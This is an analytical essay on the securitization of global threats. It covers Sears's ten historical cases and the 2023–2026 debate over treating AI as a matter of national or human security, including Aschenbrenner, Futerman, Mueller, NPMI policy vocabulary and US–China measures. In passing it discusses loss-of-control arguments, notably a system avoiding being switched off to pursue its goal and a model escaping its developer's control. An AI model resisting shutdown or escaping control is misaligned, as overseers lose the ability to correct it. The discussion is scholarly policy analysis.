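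Still, the verdict is less secure than the one on atomic energy. The bomb had destroyed two cities by 1946, whereas no AI system in 2022 could do what Bostrom feared, so it is hard to say what response would have been sufficient then. The early appeals were also mild by Sears's own definition. Asking for more safety research is not calling for extraordinary action, and the letter on autonomous weapons was mainly about an arms race, not human extinction. Governments may have failed to take emergency measures partly because hardly anyone with standing had clearly asked for them.

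According to Belfield, Sears had proposed a paper on AI and "the tragedy of great power politics", with scenarios called "Superintelligence" and "Doomsday Machine", and he hoped to turn his dissertation into a book.

### The ten cases

Sears placed the detailed studies within a wider record of ten attempts to securitize a danger on humanity's behalf. He judged four of the ten at least partly successful. The table adds the main steps states took in each case.

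| Issue | What states did | Sears's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | At least partial success |
| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | At least partial success |
| Ozone hole | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | At least partial success |
| Nuclear winter | US–Soviet arms reductions from 1987 | At least partial success |
| Control of atomic energy | Talks deadlocked in 1946 | Failure |
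| Global warming | UN climate convention of 1992, without binding cuts | Failure |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Treaty of 2017, which no nuclear-armed state joined | Failure |
| Artificial intelligence | National strategies and no binding agreement by 2022 | Failure |
| Climate emergency | Declarations and nationally chosen targets | Failure |
| Biodiversity loss | Convention of 1992 and a series of missed targets | Failure |

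Four successes out of ten show that rival states can act together against a common danger. But most of the successes required little of the great powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them for the time being. Manufacturers found substitutes for the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The prohibition treaty would have required nuclear-armed states to give up the weapons they valued most, and none of them signed.

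A simple explanation would be that states cooperate when they have little to lose. Sears could answer that what they stand to lose depends on the narrative, since giving up a warhead is a serious loss only for a government that fears its rival. That reply is reasonable for weapons, but it works much less well for coal and oil, which would be expensive to replace even without rivalries.

Successes can also weaken over time. The Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026* (2025) describes the non-proliferation and biological weapons treaties as under strain because tensions among key states are hindering compliance and enforcement. Sears's theory would predict this strain as rivalry grows. Because successes can weaken, a verdict on any of the ten cases depends on the year it is made.

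Belfield also asks about a case that Sears left out, the control of anti-ballistic missiles, which are designed to shoot down incoming warheads. He suggests that it was an excellent example of great-power consensus. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit these missiles in 1972, a few weeks after the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention. Each feared that a rival with good defenses might be tempted to strike first, or that both would build ever more warheads to get through the other's defenses.

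Counting the missile treaty as a success would improve the record but complicate the theory. The two governments wanted to make deterrence more stable, and each signed largely to protect its own country. If governments acting for national reasons can agree to restraint that also makes everyone safer, then consensus does not always require a humanity narrative to prevail. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defenses, so this route to consensus was no more permanent than the others.

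### Explanations that do not depend on rivalry

Other scholars have looked for causes that would operate even if the great powers trusted one another more. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, examined the control of atomic energy in the 1940s and the early climate negotiations. They concluded that policymakers who work within a system of states tend to "eternalize" global existential threats. The word suggests that policymakers come to see these threats as permanent conditions to live with, which is a poor basis for emergency action. This explanation helps with climate change, where Sears's account is weakest.

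The article on technological lock-in is about why nuclear weapons have survived long after 1946. When they were new, people disagreed about how dangerous they were. By the time the danger was widely understood, armies, alliances and budgets had grown up around them, which made them hard to remove. Deterrence can also look attractive to each generation because it offers fewer major wars, though it makes the worst case far deadlier.

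If deterrence has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, the risk of failure is about 4 percent over a leader's four-year term (1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.04) and about 63 percent over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). This makes deterrence attractive to the leader, who gets most of the benefit while later generations bear most of the expected harm.

Surveys discussed in *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* fit this pattern. Many Americans and Russians thought that a nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. Research from 1986 found that people saw nuclear war as a problem for the distant future and one they could do nothing about. Neither reason involves fear of a foreign enemy. So a humanity narrative might convince people that a danger is grave, and they might still consider unemployment and inflation bigger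 problems.

### Whether the two narratives have to compete

Sears treated the narratives of national and existential security as conflicting, but Lewis-Jones describes the two kinds of security as "often intertwined". If Lewis-Jones is right that existential security depends on states adopting it as a national interest, the question is why self-interested governments have not already done so.

Lewis-Jones attributes the failure to states' need for "ontological security", a stable sense of what they are. Nuclear weapons have become part of their owners' identity, so disarmament threatens that identity even where it would make the country safer. He thinks the same need could also encourage change. A liberal state that prepares to kill millions of civilians is acting against its own idea of decency, and its citizens may come to find that intolerable. He would replace deterrence with "common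 security", an idea from the 1980s in which states seek safety with their adversaries instead of against them.

The argument about identity is plausible but hard to test, because an ordinary fear of attack would also lead a government to keep its weapons. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal around 1990, when its external threats were receding and its political system was changing, so the case fits both explanations.

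Lewis-Jones is more combative in his working paper on deterrence, where he says that the securitization of humanity must "overwhelm" the securitization of deterrence. The two positions are easier to reconcile if one separates ends from means. The narratives have compatible ends, since a government can want both its nation and humanity to survive, but they conflict over whether to keep the arsenal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly hold that securitization at the national and global levels can work together, although an emphasis on national security often conflicts with what global security requires.

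This distinction explains more of the record than a simple contest between narratives does. The missile treaty and the American renunciation of germ weapons served both ends without requiring either superpower to give up the deterrent it relied on. The Baruch Plan would have required that. In 1946 the American and Soviet delegations both said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but they disagreed over which side would be defenseless first.

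## The dispute over securitizing AI, 2023 to 2026

Sears's study of AI ended in 2022. A new appeal on humanity's behalf followed in 2023, and four positions have since formed. Some writers want governments to securitize AI on behalf of humanity, and others on behalf of the nation. A third group would manage AI as a risk under ordinary political rules, and a fourth thinks that talk of extinction has distorted policy from the start.

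### The extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as macrosecuritization with a threat logic. The danger is extinction, the referent object is humanity, and the comparison is with nuclear weapons, which have long led governments to take exceptional measures.

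That seems right about the danger and the referent object, but it seems to overstate the remedy. The signatories asked only for priority, not for extraordinary measures. A government could agree fully and respond by spending only a little more on research. Leaving out the remedy allowed people who disagreed about whether to keep building the technology to sign together, but it also left unclear what would count as acceptance.

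Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, discussed remedies in more detail. In Beijing in March 2024, they warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and recommended technical research together with international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this a risk-based macrosecuritization because humanity is still the referent object, but governments could adopt the measures through ordinary agreements.

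The researcher Gideon Futerman, who favors securitizing AI for humanity, sees two advantages over the long campaign on climate change. AI companies have publicly acknowledged that their products might endanger everyone, so they would find it harder than oil companies did to deny the danger later. A moratorium on advanced AI would also disrupt far fewer lives than giving up fossil fuels. The first advantage is weaker, because signing a one-sentence statement required very little of the companies, and they went on building larger models.

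### Aschenbrenner's case for national security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had founded an AI investment firm, argued for a national effort in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then improve very quickly until they were superintelligent, or far more capable than people. He thought the first country to have superintelligence might gain a military advantage decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

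Given that forecast, Aschenbrenner thought free countries would soon be in danger if China built such machines first or stole them, and that a private company could not keep out a foreign intelligence service. He therefore expected the US government to run a national project. He also thought a lead would make everyone safer. He believed researchers could probably solve the problem of controlling superintelligence in a matter of months, but a country only weeks ahead of its rival could not take that long without losing its lead. Once the United States and its allies were clearly going to win, he thought, they could offer China a share of the benefits in exchange for an agreement.

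Futerman used Sears's theory to reply that summer. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" in the essay and 6 of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three concerned a race with China and only one clearly concerned AI's danger to humanity. He concluded that Aschenbrenner was promoting the narrative that Sears had linked to failure, and was helping to create the race he claimed to describe. Officials who believe that survival depends on being first will race even if no rival is close. For example, the United States continued the Manhattan Project after the German bomb effort had failed, and later worried about a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

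The word counts are weaker evidence than the history. Aschenbrenner was writing partly for people who work on national security, and a writer can appeal to the nation constantly while regarding it as the best available way to protect everyone. The two men's main disagreement is whether a government would ever use its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner assumes it would, but Futerman doubts that officials who have been told the nation's survival depends on AI would ever consider the lead large enough to slow down, and the Manhattan Project is a fair example of the problem.

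They also disagree about war. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival would have a strong reason to attack before it was finished. If China were racing to build it too, it would already have noticed the American effort, so the United States could not avoid an attack by finishing before China noticed. Futerman thinks the same fear could bring the two sides to an agreement. Unlike the atomic bomb in 1946, superintelligence did not yet exist when he wrote, so a halt would have left the balance of power unchanged.

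That is the best argument in his reply, but it depends on each side being able to check on the other. Futerman expects such a project to be hard to hide because of its cost and size. This safeguard would disappear if the cost fell far enough.

Aschenbrenner barely discussed a pause and dismissed it as "clearly not the way". He could have argued that a pause fails if even one capable state refuses to join, but he would have had to show that such a refusal was likely. Futerman argues that a national race makes it more likely.

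### Managing AI as a risk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found both narratives in American documents and recommended relying on neither. They collected 25 texts from government bodies, technical experts and organizations, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They drew some codes from securitization theory, added others after an initial reading, and marked passages with the resulting 30. They then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times, but with "threat" only 7 times and with "adversary" once.

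The sharpest contrast is between the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite as the interim report of 2019, and President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The percentages below are shares of all codings in each document.

| Code | Security commission's report | 2023 executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
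| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission's report also contains 696 references to China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the commission followed a threat logic and the White House a risk logic. They suggest that the institutions' different mandates explain this difference and that the party in power may also contribute, though they consider the evidence about party inconclusive.

The mandate may explain more than they allow, since a national security commission's report would be expected to deal with the armed forces. The problem is clearer in a 2020 Congressional Research Service briefing on the same subject, in which "militarization" makes up 43.7 percent of codings. The service informs legislators and does not campaign for policies, so the briefing's score probably reflects its topic rather than a demand for emergency measures.

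Their policy argument does not depend on these figures. A threat logic encourages secrecy and draws money toward whatever will defeat the adversary, while a risk logic supports lasting rules that other countries can share. Many useful rules need no emergency. The executive order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and drug makers and aircraft manufacturers have long had similar duties. But a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first.

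The executive order is the leading American case of managing AI as an ordinary risk, but it is an awkward example. Its reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after 15 months. Policies made through normal politics are easy to reverse, which is an advantage in most fields but a weakness when the aim is decades of precaution.

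Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge, as Corry did, that risk management has its own dangers. They want regulation to keep up with the technology without exceptional measures. That may be impossible if Aschenbrenner is right that the decisive period will last months. But emergency powers adopted because of his forecast would remain in force even after it proved wrong.

### Doubts about the danger itself

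Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thinks the whole argument starts from a mistake. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can match people across most intellectual tasks. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024) introduced the first version of his critique, which attributes the urgency of AI governance partly to a belief that AGI could cause human extinction. The later version, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), appeared in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* with a subtitle describing AGI as an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance".

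Mueller finds three connected fallacies in the extinction scenarios. The first is the idea that a machine can have a general intelligence like a person's. The second is anthropomorphism, which attributes human goals, desires and an instinct for self-preservation to software. The third is overestimating how much power superior calculation would bring.

The charge of anthropomorphism is a strong objection to stories in which a machine comes to hate or fear people, but a weaker one to the usual argument for loss of control, which requires no feelings. A system pursuing almost any goal may act to avoid being switched off because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. A system could also be dangerous without a general, humanlike mind if it could design a pathogen or break into a power grid. The objection about power is harder to answer. Thinking does not supply electricity, factories or soldiers,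 so a machine would need people or equipment to act for it. But this protection weakens as companies connect their systems to more people and equipment.

Other critics look at who gains from talk of AGI. Predictions that it will transform everything attract investors and can make private companies look like the natural guardians of the technology. Some of the people who signed the extinction statement run those companies. Their stake in such predictions is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, but it does not show that the danger is unreal.

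A critic can reject the extinction scenario and still want strict rules. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells include a 2024 article from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whose author refused to call AI an existential threat but still asked for regulation of its "real risks". Hobson and Corry fear what the protectors of humanity might do even if the danger is real, whereas Mueller thinks the protectors have misidentified the danger.

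### Protecting model weights

The theft of model weights is a good test of these positions because nearly everyone wants to prevent it. Weights are the numbers that encode what a model learned in training, so anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Aschenbrenner wrote that he worried most about China or another adversary stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher just before progress accelerated sharply.

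Suppose the US government orders its leading AI companies to protect their model weights from Chinese spies. The referent object is the United States, and the threat is a rival. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the same security measures also keep the model away from terrorists who want help making a biological weapon, and slow the spread of powerful systems in general. People in Shanghai benefit from that as much as people in Chicago do, even though the policy is aimed at the Chinese government.

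If the order came with secrecy and a race, officials would classify information about the model's abilities, so outside researchers could no longer test it and employees could not warn the public about what they had seen. China's leaders, no longer able to copy American models, would put more money into their own and take less care. In the extreme case that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider, a state that expects to fall behind permanently might bomb its rival's data centers.

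Both versions use the same security measures, but they differ in whether independent testers can still examine the model and whether the government uses its protected lead to be careful or to go faster. Futerman thinks ordinary law could require better security without making AI a question of national survival. The United States could even publish the security standard and encourage China to adopt it, since a terrorist might steal a Chinese model too. The standard would still do little good if another developer published the weights of an equally capable model.

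### Shared words in American, European and Chinese policy

A common security standard would require governments to mean the same thing by their terms. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that they do not. They analyzed official texts from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025, and mapped which words appear close together. Their software moved a window of 15 words through each text and scored every pair of words by normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

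NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together.

The closest neighbor of "safety" was "health" (0.517) in the European texts, "robustness" (0.383) in the American texts, and "stability" (0.242) in the Chinese texts. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different objects. The EU certifies a product that must not injure people or violate their rights, the United States tries to make a system more reliable, and China supervises a service that must not disturb social order. If so, officials could agree on the wording of a declaration about AI safety and still pursue unrelated policies.

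The American result is weak, despite its high score, because the link between safety policy and robustness seems to come from a single mention of "robustness". The word appears in 15 windows, the number a single use produces as a 15-word window moves past it. "Safety" appears in 280 windows, and the published scores imply a total of about 2,000. Chance would therefore put the two words together in about two windows (280 × 15 / 2,000 ≈ 2.1), but they appear together in 14, which is why the score is high. The European finding is far more secure because "health" appears in 975 windows, which requires at least 65 mentions.

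The Chinese result is harder to interpret because the word *anquan* covers both safety and security. It would probably appear near "stability" more often than the English word "safety" does, even if the two governments had identical policies.

Neither this method nor the coding of the 25 American texts can measure a policy's effects. Guo and Zhang accept that enforcement may not match the ideal set out in official texts. Regulators can ignore a strict law or enforce a vague one harshly. To learn whether a threat logic leads to worse outcomes, a researcher would have to track budgets, inspections and company behavior after each document came out. Guo and Zhang also go too far when they say that competition cannot explain the differences because the governments are not competing over the same thing. Washington and Beijing want the same chips, even if they mean different things by "safety".

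### Measures at the end of 2026

Their argument about vocabulary does apply to the talks that the United States and China agreed to hold during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", but both meant the same meetings. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had decided that US government documents would use "super intelligence" instead. A word count would show a surge in American mentions of superintelligence that autumn, but the surge would reflect the change of name rather than a new fear of uncontrollable machines.

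The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In November, before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. After the meeting, he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

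In the same week, a new US rule began to require licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using such centers abroad to access chips they could not import. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs on AI chips among the strains on the truce between the two countries.

| Measure | Referent object | Logic |
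|---|---|---|
| US licensing of remote access to advanced chips | The United States | Threat: deny computing power to a rival |
| US–China dialogue on AI | Both countries, and indirectly everyone | Risk: exchange testing methods and discuss dangers |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both countries | Risk: prevent misunderstanding after an accident |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions | Both countries and anyone a war would reach | Risk: a standing limit on how armed forces use AI |

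The chip rule is justified by a threat but uses an ordinary procedure, since officials license many kinds of exports. It might also slow the development of systems that nobody can control. But it restrains only one side, so China has little reason to see it as protection for humanity. Better security for model weights more plausibly serves everyone, because either country can adopt it without weakening the other.

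The incident channel is closer to a nuclear hotline, which lets rivals keep their weapons while reducing the chance of an accidental war. To use it, the two governments will have to decide what counts as an incident. Both would presumably include a model that escapes its developer's control. If Guo and Zhang are right about Chinese policy, China might also want to report a model that spreads politically disruptive content, which the United States might not consider an incident. The agreement on military decisions likewise needs to define human involvement, because an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in ten seconds could count as involved.

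None of these measures amounts to the humanity securitization that Futerman wanted. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi has said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. Both leaders rejected calls from within the American technology industry to slow development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). Trump accepted the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.
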